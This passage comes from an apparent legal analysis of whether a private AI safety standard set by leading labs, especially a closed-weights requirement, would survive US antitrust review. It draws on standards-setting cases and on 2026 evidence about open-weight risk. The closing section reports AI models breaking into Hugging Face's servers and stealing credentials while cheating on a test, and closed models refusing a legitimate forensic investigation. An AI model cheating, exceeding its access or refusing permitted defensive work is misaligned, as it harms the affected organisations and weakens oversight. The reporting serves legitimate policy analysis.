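Breyer compared this with the steel companies' vote. The institute's members had a professional interest in couplings, made up less than half of those at the meeting and had not hired outsiders to vote. They had followed the letter and spirit of the rules. Breyer wrote that Clamp-All would have to show at least that the institute had blocked a helpful standard and had used unfair or improper methods to do it, but Clamp-All had no evidence of either.

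Clamp-All had itself benefited from a standard. For several years it was the only seller in Massachusetts because only its coupling met the state's requirements, and it still had about 65 percent of the market there. A strict standard can sometimes help a small firm with an expensive product, and an AI developer that specialises in safety might gain from strict tests.

The labs could use Breyer's reasoning to defend a certificate that tells buyers what tests a model has passed. It helps them less if cloud providers refuse to host models without the certificate, because buyers then lose the choice that the information was supposed to improve. The institute's specification also described only its members' product, while SAFA would judge every developer's models.

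### Lamps for boat trailers

Dennis and George Moore, a son and father in California, made lamps for boat trailers. Federal law set brightness requirements for these lamps, but the government did not test them before sale. Trailer manufacturers that fitted non-compliant lamps could face fines and have to buy back the trailers, so their trade association ran a programme to certify trailers that met the federal requirements.

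At the association's annual meeting in September 1976, an executive said under questioning that the association was investigating the Moores' lamp and those of two other companies. The association then bought one of the Moores' lamps on the open market and sent it to an independent laboratory, where it failed. The California Highway Patrol also found, in three reports, that the Moores' lamps did not comply. The association wrote to the Moores in January 1977 and received no answer. In February it told its members that it could not certify trailers with these lamps, but that it knew of no restriction on selling them. It also offered to show members the test reports.

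The Moores sued, and the judge told the jury that the association would be liable if it had acted either to suppress competition or in an "unreasonable and arbitrary manner". The jury awarded the Moores $200,000 in damages, which the judge reduced to $167,201 and then tripled. *Moore v. Boating Industry Associations* (1985), an appeals court opinion by Judge Coffey, upheld the antitrust verdict.

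The Supreme Court then decided *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the case of the expelled office-supply shop, and ordered the appeals court to reconsider. The appeals court reversed itself in *Moore v. Boating Industry Associations* (1987), in an opinion by Wyatt, and held that arbitrary treatment was not enough to violate the Sherman Act. The Moores had no evidence of an anticompetitive purpose, and the trailer manufacturers had no obvious reason for one, since they bought lamps rather than making them. The Moores also had no evidence that the manufacturers had agreed to stop buying from them. The failed tests and the risk of fines were enough to explain why any manufacturer might choose another lamp.

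The Moores later redesigned their lamp, and the California Highway Patrol found that it complied. In October 1978 the association told its members they could use the lamp on certified trailers.

The labs could cite Moore if a developer complained only that SAFA had handled its application badly. But the comparison is limited because the trailer association was checking compliance with the government's standard, while SAFA would write its own. The labs would also have a competitive motive that the trailer manufacturers lacked. One of the Moores' competitors belonged to the trailer association, but it had no vote.

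### Signs of a sound basis and of pretext

The cases suggest six things a court could examine in a safety standard, though the Supreme Court has never issued a checklist. The table applies them to AI.

| What a court could examine | Suggests a sound basis | Suggests a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the hazard | Tests that outsiders can repeat show that the model gives real help with a serious attack | The labs describe a danger in general terms and publish no tests |
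| Fit between hazard and requirement | The duty covers only models with the dangerous ability | The labs cite a biological danger but restrict models that know little biology |
| Equal treatment of equal risks | The labs' own models face the same tests and consequences | A lab's model gets an exemption despite the same score |
| Control of the decision | Experts with no stake decide after hearing both sides | Employees of the labs cast the deciding votes |
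| Consistency over time | The body changes its rule when the evidence changes, whoever benefits | The rule becomes stricter each time a competitor catches up |
| Documents | Internal messages discuss how to reduce the danger | Internal messages discuss how to win back customers |

The strongest evidence against the defendants in *Allied Tube* and *Hydrolevel* was their methods, combined with control of the decision by people who had a stake in it. In *Allied Tube*, this outweighed the evidence of a hazard, even though the concern about fumes was real. Clamp-All lost because it could not show improper control or unfair methods. The court decided *Moore* on the lack of a motive and of any agreement to boycott, and independent tests made the association's innocent explanation much stronger.

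Equal treatment and consistency supported the trailer association, though they did not decide any of these cases. The association had questioned two other companies' lamps along with the Moores', and it accepted the redesigned lamp while the Moores were still suing. A body that wanted only to hurt the Moores would have had little reason to do so.

Google and OpenAI have published some models' weights and publicly supported open-weight models, so a court could ask what had changed if they now voted to keep the most capable models closed. New test results would be a good answer, as would evidence that the older models were much weaker. A sudden loss of customers to DeepSeek, with no new evidence about safety, would look much worse.

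Internal documents can reveal a motive that the official record does not show. Hydrolevel might never have sued if nobody had learned who was behind the letter. But courts have to read internal messages carefully, because an employee who writes that a rule "will hurt open-weight developers" may want that result or may be warning colleagues about it. The message becomes more damaging if the labs then rejected a cheaper rule that would have been just as safe.

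How a company uses a standard after its adoption can matter too. In *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube*, the companies that had influenced the decision also used it to persuade customers not to buy the competitor's product. A lab that truthfully told customers which models had passed SAFA's tests would have a stronger legal position than one that called every untested model dangerous.

### Why courts avoid the engineering

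None of these cases decided whether the excluded product was safe. The Moores never asked the jury to find that their lamps met the federal requirements. In Clamp-All's case, Breyer admitted that the judges could not understand why one test report was relevant, and gave that as a reason to exclude the report when no expert explained it.

Judges and jurors have little training in fire chemistry or the evaluation of AI models, and each side can usually hire a qualified expert to support its view. A court can much more easily establish who voted, who paid for them to attend and who drafted a letter. The Fifth Circuit had the same concern when it refused to review every decision about sucker rods.

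Courts also worry about discouraging honest warnings. In *Allied Tube*, Justice White pointed out that a company could argue in good faith that a competitor's product was hazardous, win the argument and then face a suit for triple damages in which a jury would have to decide whether the product was safe. He feared that companies would stop speaking frankly in standards committees at a time when more than 400 private organisations were producing standards that governments relied on.

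The antitrust agencies supported Indian Head before the appeals court in *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, by Ginsburg, Cannon and colleagues. But they also said that companies that give a standards body accurate technical information about a competitor's safety problems would generally not violate the rule of reason. They took no position on whether Allied had done so. A lab could therefore show SAFA how easily someone had removed the safeguards from a competitor's model, as long as the demonstration was accurate.

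A careful committee can still reach the wrong answer, and a court that focuses on procedure might not correct it. If SAFA had independent experts, public hearings and an appeals process, a court might uphold a standard that drove a good model off the market because of a technical mistake. Private rules have another weakness, which Robert Pitofsky, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, noted in *Self Regulation and Antitrust*. A government regulator is more likely to consider views from outside the industry. SAFA could invite those views, but it would not have to consider them.

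Courts have to consider some technical evidence, because even a standard developed through good procedures can include a requirement with no plausible connection to the hazard. A judge does not need to know exactly how dangerous a model is to see that a rule about biological weapons should not cover a model that only generates music.

### A sound rule with a bad motive

Suppose internal messages show that the labs want to eliminate a free competitor. Suppose also that independent tests show the competitor's model can guide an untrained person through a serious attack, and that the labs keep their own models with that ability off the market too.

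The rule would probably survive. In *Chicago Board of Trade* (1918), the Supreme Court said that intent, whether good or bad, does not by itself decide whether a restraint is legal. It matters mainly because it helps a court interpret the facts and predict the effects. Companies nearly always hope to gain from the standards they support, so few standards would survive if that hope were enough to make them illegal.

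The bad motive would still make the labs' case harder. A court would examine the tests more closely and ask whether the labs had chosen them because the competitor's model would fail. It might also ask what result an honest process would have produced. The answer was fairly clear in *Allied Tube*, because the expert panel had already approved the plastic conduit and the vote would almost certainly have approved it too without the recruits. If independent experts had recommended the AI rule before the labs voted on it, the developer would struggle to show that the labs' motive made a difference.

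### A weak rule adopted sincerely

The opposite case is a group that honestly believes in a rule with little evidence behind it. The American Medical Association (AMA) is the best example. Its code of ethics barred doctors from associating professionally with "unscientific practitioners", and the AMA used the rule to discourage doctors from working with chiropractors, who treat patients mainly by manipulating the spine. Chester Wilk and three other chiropractors sued.

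In *Wilk v. AMA*, the trial judge accepted that the AMA's main motive for boycotting chiropractors was a sincere concern about scientific method in patient care. But the AMA also had to show that this concern was objectively reasonable throughout the boycott. It could not, because witnesses on both sides testified that some chiropractic treatments worked, and the AMA itself had recognised in the 1970s that the profession was changing, yet kept the rule until 1980. The appeals court upheld the finding of liability and an order that the AMA publicise the judgment widely.

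The same appeals court had ruled for the trailer association three years earlier, even assuming that the association had acted arbitrarily. The two rulings are compatible because the AMA had organised a boycott and needed a good reason for it, while the trailer manufacturers had not agreed to refuse anything. Sincere labs with weak evidence would therefore be fairly safe if they only published advice, and much less safe if they made cloud providers drop the models they distrusted.

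The court designed its test for the AMA around patient care, and other courts might not apply it to AI. It is still a sensible guide, because the sincerity of those who set a standard does little to protect the firm they exclude. People readily convince themselves that a competitor's product is dangerous, and the steel companies may well have done so.

### Precaution when the evidence is thin

The hardest case for AI is a requirement meant to prevent a possible catastrophe for which there is little evidence so far. Labs can't wait for AI-assisted pandemics to happen before deciding how to prevent them. But if they could justify any rule by imagining a large enough harm, they could exclude almost anyone.

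Suppose a requirement would halve the yearly risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, and would cost customers $20 million a year in higher prices. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the expected saving is:

½ × 1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $50 million a year

The requirement is then worth its cost. If the risk is instead 1 in 1 million, the expected saving is only $500,000 and customers pay far too much. The result depends almost entirely on the size of the risk, which experts cannot measure and may estimate very differently. A court would also first have to decide whether it could count such safety benefits at all, which the next section discusses.

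No well-known antitrust case has tested a private rule of this sort. *Allied Tube* is the closest, because toxic fumes from a fire in a tower block could have killed many people and the evidence was uncertain. But because the meeting had been packed, the court did not need to decide how much caution the evidence would have justified.

A court could still check whether the labs had acted as if they took an uncertain danger seriously. They should be able to explain, step by step, how the harm could happen, and say which steps they had tested. They should accept the same limits on their own models, even when that costs them sales. A lab would have trouble explaining why it demanded proof of danger before restricting its own release but proof of safety before allowing a competitor's.

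The labs should also say what evidence would lead them to relax the rule, and set a date to look for it. The association revised the electrical code every three years, which let it allow plastic conduit in low buildings first and in taller ones later. Three years is a long time in AI, and a small developer could run out of money before then. A review every few months, with the right to submit new tests at any time, would make a precautionary rule easier to defend.

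## Safety as a justification, and less restrictive alternatives

A precautionary rule may prevent far more harm than it causes and still be unlawful, because courts do not accept every kind of benefit as a reason to restrain competition. The labs would probably defend such a rule with an argument in five steps:

1. The hazard is real.
2. Buyers cannot judge it for themselves.
3. A common rule reduces it.
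4. Antitrust law counts that reduction as a benefit.
5. No milder rule would do nearly as well.

An excluded developer can attack any of these, but the labs' greatest legal difficulty is getting a court to count the benefit at all.

### The hazard, the buyers and the common rule

An excluded developer will probably argue that its model poses little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same help with a cyberattack, keeping another one off the market protects nobody. To answer this argument, the labs would need tests that compare the excluded model with what attackers already have.

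The claim about buyers is stronger for someone using a chatbot at home, who cannot test it for hidden dangers, than for a large bank, which can hire specialists to do so. When the AMA defended its boycott of chiropractors, it similarly argued that patients cannot judge medical care and that the boycott helped them by showing which practitioners doctors considered scientific. Its economist called this "nonverbal communication". Manion (1990), in *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, agreed with the trial judge that the theory was speculative. The economist had no study to support it and no survey showing that patients were confused. The labs could avoid that mistake by testing how well customers judge the safety of models with and without a certificate.

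The usual argument for a common rule is that competition discourages caution. A lab that spends three more months on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each lab tests less than it would if the others also waited. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, calls this a race to the bottom and argues that cooperation among the labs could prevent it.

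A developer could reply that the rule will not bind everyone, so customers who lose access to an uncertified model may turn to a foreign one with weaker safeguards. A common rule also means that if SAFA chooses a poor test, every developer may miss the same danger. The labs' argument has a legal weakness too, because it relies on competition being the cause of the danger, and the Supreme Court has twice rejected defences of that kind.

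### Engineers, dentists and the dangers of competition

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of whom worked as consultants on projects such as bridges, factories and airports. Its code of ethics barred members from quoting a price before a client had chosen an engineer. The client chose an engineer on reputation, negotiated a fee and could approach another only if the talks failed. An engineer had to withdraw if the client insisted on comparing prices.

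The government sued in 1972, and the society replied that its ban protected the public. It argued that engineers who competed on price would bid low and then spend too little time on their designs, which could make buildings wasteful or dangerous. The trial judge ruled against the society without deciding whether this was true.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge did not need to decide whether the society's ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The ban could work as the society described only by keeping prices up, so the defence confirmed the harm to competition. The Court called the argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

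The Court accepted that low-priced work may be poor. A client may decide to pay more for quality, and an engineer may refuse to quote until the job is clear. But the society had imposed its own view of the costs and benefits on every client. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also cause serious harm, so exempting dangerous products would leave the Act covering little.

The society also pointed out that Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the same way. The Court answered that one buyer's preference does not entitle sellers to impose it on all other buyers. If a government department bought only closed-weight models, that would not entitle the labs to make every other customer do the same.

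In the U.S. Supreme Court case *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists argued that they were protecting the quality of care by refusing to send X-rays to insurers. Insurers had asked for X-rays with claims so that they could pay only for the cheapest adequate treatment. In 1976 some Indiana dentists formed a federation whose members had to refuse. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. Insurers there had to find more expensive ways to check claims or stop checking them.

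The federation argued that X-rays alone are a poor basis for diagnosis, so insurers who relied on them might refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court unanimously rejected this argument, first because the dentists, like the engineers, were assuming that customers with more information would make dangerous choices. Second, the Federal Trade Commission had found no evidence that any patient had suffered or that any insurer's decision had been medically wrong. Insurers' clerks could not reject a treatment because of an X-ray, since only a licensed dentist could make that judgment. One founder's earlier remark to colleagues that "the name of the game is money" also weakened the federation's case.

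The dentists also claimed that state law barred the clerks from evaluating X-rays. The Court found no such law, and added that competitors cannot justify collusion just by showing that it prevents something illegal. The labs would therefore need more than a developer's violation of a state AI law to justify excluding its model.

Hassabis may be right that competition is pushing AI ahead faster than our understanding of it. Congress could act on that concern, but in an antitrust trial it would sound much like the engineers' argument. The labs would do better to identify a specific danger in certain models and show how their rule reduces it.

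### Standards that inform buyers or improve a product

The engineers and the dentists withheld information that customers wanted, whereas a safety certificate gives customers more information. If SAFA published its test results, a small company could compare models it couldn't test itself, and developers would have a reason to compete on safety. Courts readily accept benefits like these. In the dentists' case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a restraint can be justified if, for example, it makes a market or the supply of products more efficient.

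The labs get some further help from a footnote in the engineers' case, where the U.S. Supreme Court noted that lower courts had upheld sales restrictions meant to protect the public from harm or the seller from liability. But the Court added the condition that such restrictions have no anticompetitive effect. A lab that limits the use of its own model could often meet that condition, but the labs together could not if a developer had already proved that their standard harmed competition.

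The labs would probably also fail if they described the restriction as part of the product, for example by claiming to sell "closed-weight AI" as a distinct product. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs US college sports, tried this defense when athletes challenged its limits on what universities could give them, arguing that amateurism was part of what it offered the public. In *NCAA v. Alston*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) replied that competitors cannot escape review by relabelling a restraint as a product feature.

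### Protecting people who buy nothing

Information helps buyers, but the main victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have bought a model. Suppose a standard raises the price by $0.05 a unit. The added safety is worth $0.02 to buyers, because it lowers their legal risk, and it spares other people $0.10 in expected harm.

Buyers: $0.02 − $0.05 = −$0.03 a unit

Everyone: $0.02 + $0.10 − $0.05 = +$0.07 a unit

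A safety standard could leave buyers worse off but still benefit people overall. Lawyers disagree about whether antitrust law allows courts to consider the effects on everyone or only those on buyers.

The cases mostly favour considering only competition and its effects on customers. In *Alston*, the U.S. Supreme Court said it had regularly rejected the argument that a restraint should be excused because it serves other social aims. Its examples included the engineers and defence lawyers who had jointly refused court appointments until the government raised their pay. The Court said defendants with such aims should ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers have done.

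The Seventh Circuit's first ruling in the chiropractors' case, *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), comes closest to the labs' situation. The court said doctors could try to persuade legislators that chiropractic endangered the public, but their concern for people who were not their patients, "however genuine and well-informed", did not justify economic measures against a competitor. In the court's view, private groups may not act as if they were government regulators. By the same reasoning, a lab's concern for a hospital that might suffer a cyberattack would not justify excluding another developer's model.

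Justice Harry Blackmun took a more flexible view in the engineers' case. He agreed that the society's ban was unlawful, because it applied even when a client had given several engineers full details of a project. But he would not rule out justifying a professional rule by benefits other than competition. A medical association's minimum standards for certification, for example, might reduce the number of doctors and still be important. *Professional Association Permitted to Raise Public Welfare Justification*, a law-review comment on the first chiropractors' trial, reported that the trial court had let a professional body defend itself by proving a public benefit. The appeals court later overturned the verdict. Blackmun was also writing about professions with a long history of regulating themselves, which AI companies do not have.

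Supporters of the broader view can argue that harm to outsiders is a market failure. The price of a model does not include the cost of attacks on other people, so competition may reward a developer for ignoring that cost. This argument is sound economics, but it also applies to engineering. Most people who cross a bridge did not hire its engineer, and the Supreme Court still rejected the engineers' safety defence.

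*Alston* may make it a little easier for the labs to justify their standards on safety grounds. The Open Markets Institute's *Supreme Court Punts On Real Change for NCAA Players With Narrow Decision* criticized the ruling for implicitly approving the weighing of benefits in one market (to sports fans) against harm in another (to athletes). That reads a lot into the ruling, since the athletes had not disputed the comparison. The fans were also customers, unlike the victims of a cyberattack.

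European Union law explicitly exempts restrictive agreements that have enough offsetting benefits. Hua and Belfield (2021) suggest in *AI & Antitrust* that some cooperation on AI safety could rely on this exemption. Companies would have to show that consumers received a fair share of the benefits and that the restriction was indispensable, a stricter test than the US approach to less restrictive alternatives.

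In the United States, the labs would probably lose if their only justification were the safety of outsiders. They would have a better chance if they showed that customers want to protect outsiders, perhaps because a company whose model helps an attacker may face lawsuits and bad publicity. If buyers in the example valued the added safety at $0.06 instead of $0.02, they would gain from the standard even at the higher price.

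### How the AMA's patient-care defence failed

The Seventh Circuit allowed the AMA one defence that went beyond competition. In 1963 the AMA had set up a Committee on Quackery, which worked to eliminate chiropractic. In 1966 the AMA labelled the profession an unscientific cult, which made it unethical for doctors to refer patients to chiropractors, accept patients from them or teach them.

Chiropractors sued the AMA in 1976, and a jury found for the AMA in 1981. The Seventh Circuit ordered a new trial because the judge had let the jury consider the doctors' concern for the public in general, but it allowed the AMA to rely on doctors' concern for their own patients. If the chiropractors proved harm to competition, the AMA would have to prove four things. Judge Susan Getzendanner heard the second trial without a jury, and the table gives her findings in *Wilk v. American Medical Ass'n* (N.D.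 Ill. 1987).

| What the AMA had to prove | What the judge found |
|---|---|
| It had a genuine concern for scientific method in the care of doctors' own patients | Proved, though with some doubt. The AMA had also attacked other treatments it considered unscientific, such as the cancer remedy Krebiozen |
| The concern was objectively reasonable | Not proved for the whole boycott. The committee had some evidence that chiropractors treated certain back injuries better than doctors did, but it never followed this up |
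| The concern was the main motive | Proved, although AMA records often referred to chiropractors as competitors |
| Nothing less harmful to competition would have met the concern adequately | Not proved. The AMA had no evidence that public education had failed or was beyond its means |

On the last point, the judge noted that medical societies had already changed Americans' health habits through publicity. Nobody had shown that a similar campaign about chiropractic would have worked less well than a boycott. On appeal, the AMA argued that its rule had barely affected chiropractors' costs. Manion rejected this because the AMA's stated aim had been to eliminate the profession, which all fifty states had licensed by the time the committee disbanded.

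The patient-care defence may no longer exist. Manion acknowledged that later Supreme Court decisions, including the dentists' case, may have undermined it, but he did not have to decide whether they had, because the AMA had lost anyway.

The defence would also fit the labs poorly. A lab that refuses to connect its own assistant to a model it distrusts is protecting its own customers, much as a doctor protects a patient. But a standard that keeps the model off every major cloud affects people who have never dealt with the lab, so it looks more like the AMA's campaign against the whole profession.

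### Who must prove that a milder rule exists

The AMA had to prove that no less restrictive approach would have been adequate. In an ordinary rule-of-reason case, the plaintiff has to prove that an adequate alternative exists, as Hovenkamp (2021) explains in discussing the college athletes' case. A lab that relied on a defence like the AMA's might therefore bear a burden of proof that would otherwise fall on the developer.

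According to Arthur, antitrust lawyers had wondered whether a useful agreement must be the least restrictive one imaginable. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *NCAA v. Alston* that it need not be. A skilled lawyer can almost always think of a slightly milder rule, and companies would avoid useful cooperation if judges struck down every agreement that could be improved. An alternative counts against an agreement only if it is substantially less restrictive and still achieves the benefits that the defendants have proved.

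The NCAA lost under this test. The trial judge had found that some of its limits, including those on tutoring and graduate school scholarships, were "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary" to keep college sports distinct from professional ones. The judge left the ban on salary-like payments in place and let the NCAA propose its own definition of an education-related benefit.

An excluded developer would therefore have to explain how its alternative would work and what it would cost, preferably with evidence from somewhere that already uses it. The labs would not have to defend every detail of their standard. In the pipe couplings case, Breyer similarly asked whether a standard was unnecessarily harmful, not whether it was perfect.

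How closely a less restrictive alternative must match the original rule's results may depend on what is at stake. Suppose the labs' rule would cut AI-assisted attacks from 100 a year to 10, while a milder rule would cut them to 12 and let five more developers stay in the market. If a typical attack steals a few passwords, a court would probably treat the two rules as equally effective. But if each attack could kill thousands of people, the two extra attacks a year would give the labs a good argument for the stricter rule, provided the court was willing to take those deaths into account.

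### Labels, outcome rules and shared costs

A certificate divides models into those that pass and those that fail. A graded label could instead rate each model from A to D for resistance to misuse and let customers choose. A bank might require an A, while a company that uses a model only to sort photographs might accept a C. The label would inform buyers at least as well as the certificate and exclude fewer developers.

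A graded label would do little to stop a criminal, who might prefer a model graded D. The labs could use that to defend a stricter rule, but if they say they aim to inform buyers, the graded label is an obvious less restrictive alternative. If they say instead that buyers cannot be trusted to choose safe models, they need the court to accept protecting people other than the buyers as a justification.

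A rule can also set a limit on harm instead of banning a type of product. For plastic conduit, the electrical code could have limited the toxic fumes any conduit gave off in a fire and let manufacturers decide how to meet the limit. Such a rule allows new designs and also covers dangerous versions of the familiar product.

The weakness of a standard based on outcomes is that someone has to measure them. Suppose 40 products share a suspect design and four of them are dangerous. A ban removes all 40. A test that catches three of the dangerous products and wrongly fails two safe ones removes five, but leaves one dangerous product on sale. The test is less restrictive, and for most hazards a court would probably prefer it. The labs could defend a ban if the remaining product might cause a catastrophe, or if developers could easily train their models to pass the test.

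Sharing the cost of tests would exclude fewer developers without weakening the tests. In the earlier example, a leading lab sold 500 million units, a competitor sold 25 million, and each paid $5 million for evaluations. If they split the $10 million in proportion to sales, the lab would pay about $9.5 million and the competitor about $0.5 million, or about $0.019 a unit for both. Felstead makes the related suggestion that labs share computing power for safety work, partly to support smaller developers.

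Sharing the cost of testing has drawbacks. A charge that grows with sales adds to the cost of every unit, as the coal wage did, so it may push up prices. Small developers might also submit weak models for testing because others would be paying most of the bill. An independent administrator would have to collect the sales figures, since competitors should not exchange them directly.

The labs would also object to paying for their competitors' tests. The federal appeals court that covers California requires an alternative to be virtually as effective without significantly increasing costs, and this one would nearly double the leading lab's bill. A developer might do better to propose that everyone share only the cost of designing the tests, which SAFA would have to cover anyway, and that each developer pay to run its own.

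## Closed weights as a safety requirement

Requirement (a) excludes any developer that publishes the weights of a highly capable model, however much it spends on safety, so sharing the cost of tests would not help such a developer. To defend the requirement, the labs would need evidence that publishing the weights is itself dangerous and that no less restrictive measure would deal with the danger.

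### Why publication is different

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair faults and withdraw the model. US government restrictions in June 2026 effectively forced Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. No government could have done that to a model people had already downloaded. The developer of a downloaded model also cannot monitor the copies or stop users from removing safeguards, and a repair reaches only users who install it.

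Both sides largely accept these facts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes the risk of misuse from a dangerous open-weight model as persistent and irreversible. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the Microsoft letter that Huang promoted that month, supports open weights but concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks".

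The case for keeping weights closed is that a developer can never take them back once they are published, whereas it can correct the mistake of withholding a safe model by publishing it later. This is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, especially if society could not quickly defend against the danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models might enable serious misuse if developers released their weights, even with safeguards.

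### What the labs said in July 2026

The argument over open weights became heated after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models, and announced that it would publish the weights. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, and Microsoft organised the letter of 24 July in response. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), 235 companies had signed by 2 August, including Amazon and, after some delay, OpenAI. Google also signed, so the three largest cloud providers have all publicly supported open weights.

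The letter argues that open weights lower costs, give customers control over their data and let many outside researchers look for flaws. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models are not safe just because they are closed. It asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions but does not discuss private standards.

Anthropic did not sign. In a reply on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter controls on chip exports to China and on large-scale distillation. He also wrote that testing should determine whether open models pose an increased risk, rather than anyone deciding in advance.

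That last point could hurt the labs in court. If Anthropic voted for requirement (a), an excluded developer could ask why the company now supported a rule that treats every highly capable open-weight model as too dangerous to publish.

Amodei disputed the letter's claim that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. His argument is about biology and does not measure what any open-weight model can do. Anthropic has published assessments of its own closed models. In 2025 it tightened the protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain weapons.

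OpenAI has said less. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists in July that the company believed in access and considered it good to have more models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that a spokesperson described open source as part of "democratizing access" but wanted it to operate within a national framework that the company had not explained. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was much more hostile. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes his post on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". A plaintiff would show a jury that post, but it is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives because the company signed the letter within days.

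Critics such as David Sacks, an administration adviser, say that extra scrutiny of open weights could entrench the largest companies. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* argues that Anthropic's real motive is to control the technology. But the letter's supporters have commercial interests too. Besides Nvidia, Forlini points to companies such as Replit, which builds products on other developers' models and would benefit from cheaper ones.

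### How much does one more open model add?

The main argument against requiring closed weights is that one more open-weight model may add little risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration assessed this marginal risk in a July 2024 review for the White House. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The labs could fairly say that this conclusion is out of date because models have become far more capable since then, but the review's method is still in use.

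OpenAI applied that method before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, imitating an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Overall, the modified model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk, but it was slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

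Wallace and colleagues did not give the competing open-weight models the same treatment, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. But a model that adds little is not necessarily harmless. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that on one of OpenAI's biology tests, the best models of the time scored within five percentage points of its estimate for human experts.

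Comparing each model only with those already available creates another problem, because every release makes the next one look less important. Suppose each new open-weight model leads to 5 percent more successful attacks than before, and a standards body considers that acceptable. After ten releases the number of attacks has risen by:

1.05¹⁰ − 1 = 63 percent

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The framework recommends that open-weight models count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones, since their developers cannot control what happens after release. The labs could cite this as evidence that treating open weights more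 strictly is not just a pretext, because a competitor has accepted the principle. The framework also supports full publication when the risk is low.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

### What open-weight models could do in 2026

The best evidence is about cyberattacks. In its July 2026 analysis, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released that February on short tasks and those released the previous November on simulated attacks on whole networks. Safeguards rarely hindered the testers. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models,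 an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. CAISI (2026) reported the following results.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
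| Software flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the agencies switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

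These results give a court evidence of a real hazard, because a model that anyone can download can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended company network without help. They also show that the safety benefit of closed weights depends on the model. Keeping another model of Kimi K3's ability closed would now do little to prevent cyberattacks, because attackers can already download Kimi K3. But when the agencies ran their tests, publishing the weights of a leading US model would have given attackers much more capability than they could already download. Neither agency's results cover biology.

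Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and argues that the United States should build safer ones. This complicates the labs' case, because a private American standard might persuade Mistral or Cohere to keep a model closed while criminals went on downloading Chinese models. Even if the major cloud providers refused to host those models, attackers could run them elsewhere.

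### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the best example of an open-weight model helping a defender. In July an autonomous AI system broke into the company's servers through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. To find out what the attacker had done, Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

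The closed-weight models' safeguards blocked the analysis because the log was full of real attack commands, and the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the work in hours, when it would usually take days. No stolen credentials or attack data left its systems. In a later report, the company identified the models that had refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026).

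The attackers were OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model the company had not yet released. They broke in while trying to cheat on an internal test. Closed weights therefore did not prevent the attack, and an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, helped investigate it. When AISI ran its tests, it considered GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. A capability limit strict enough to keep GLM-5.2 closed would also have denied it to Hugging Face.

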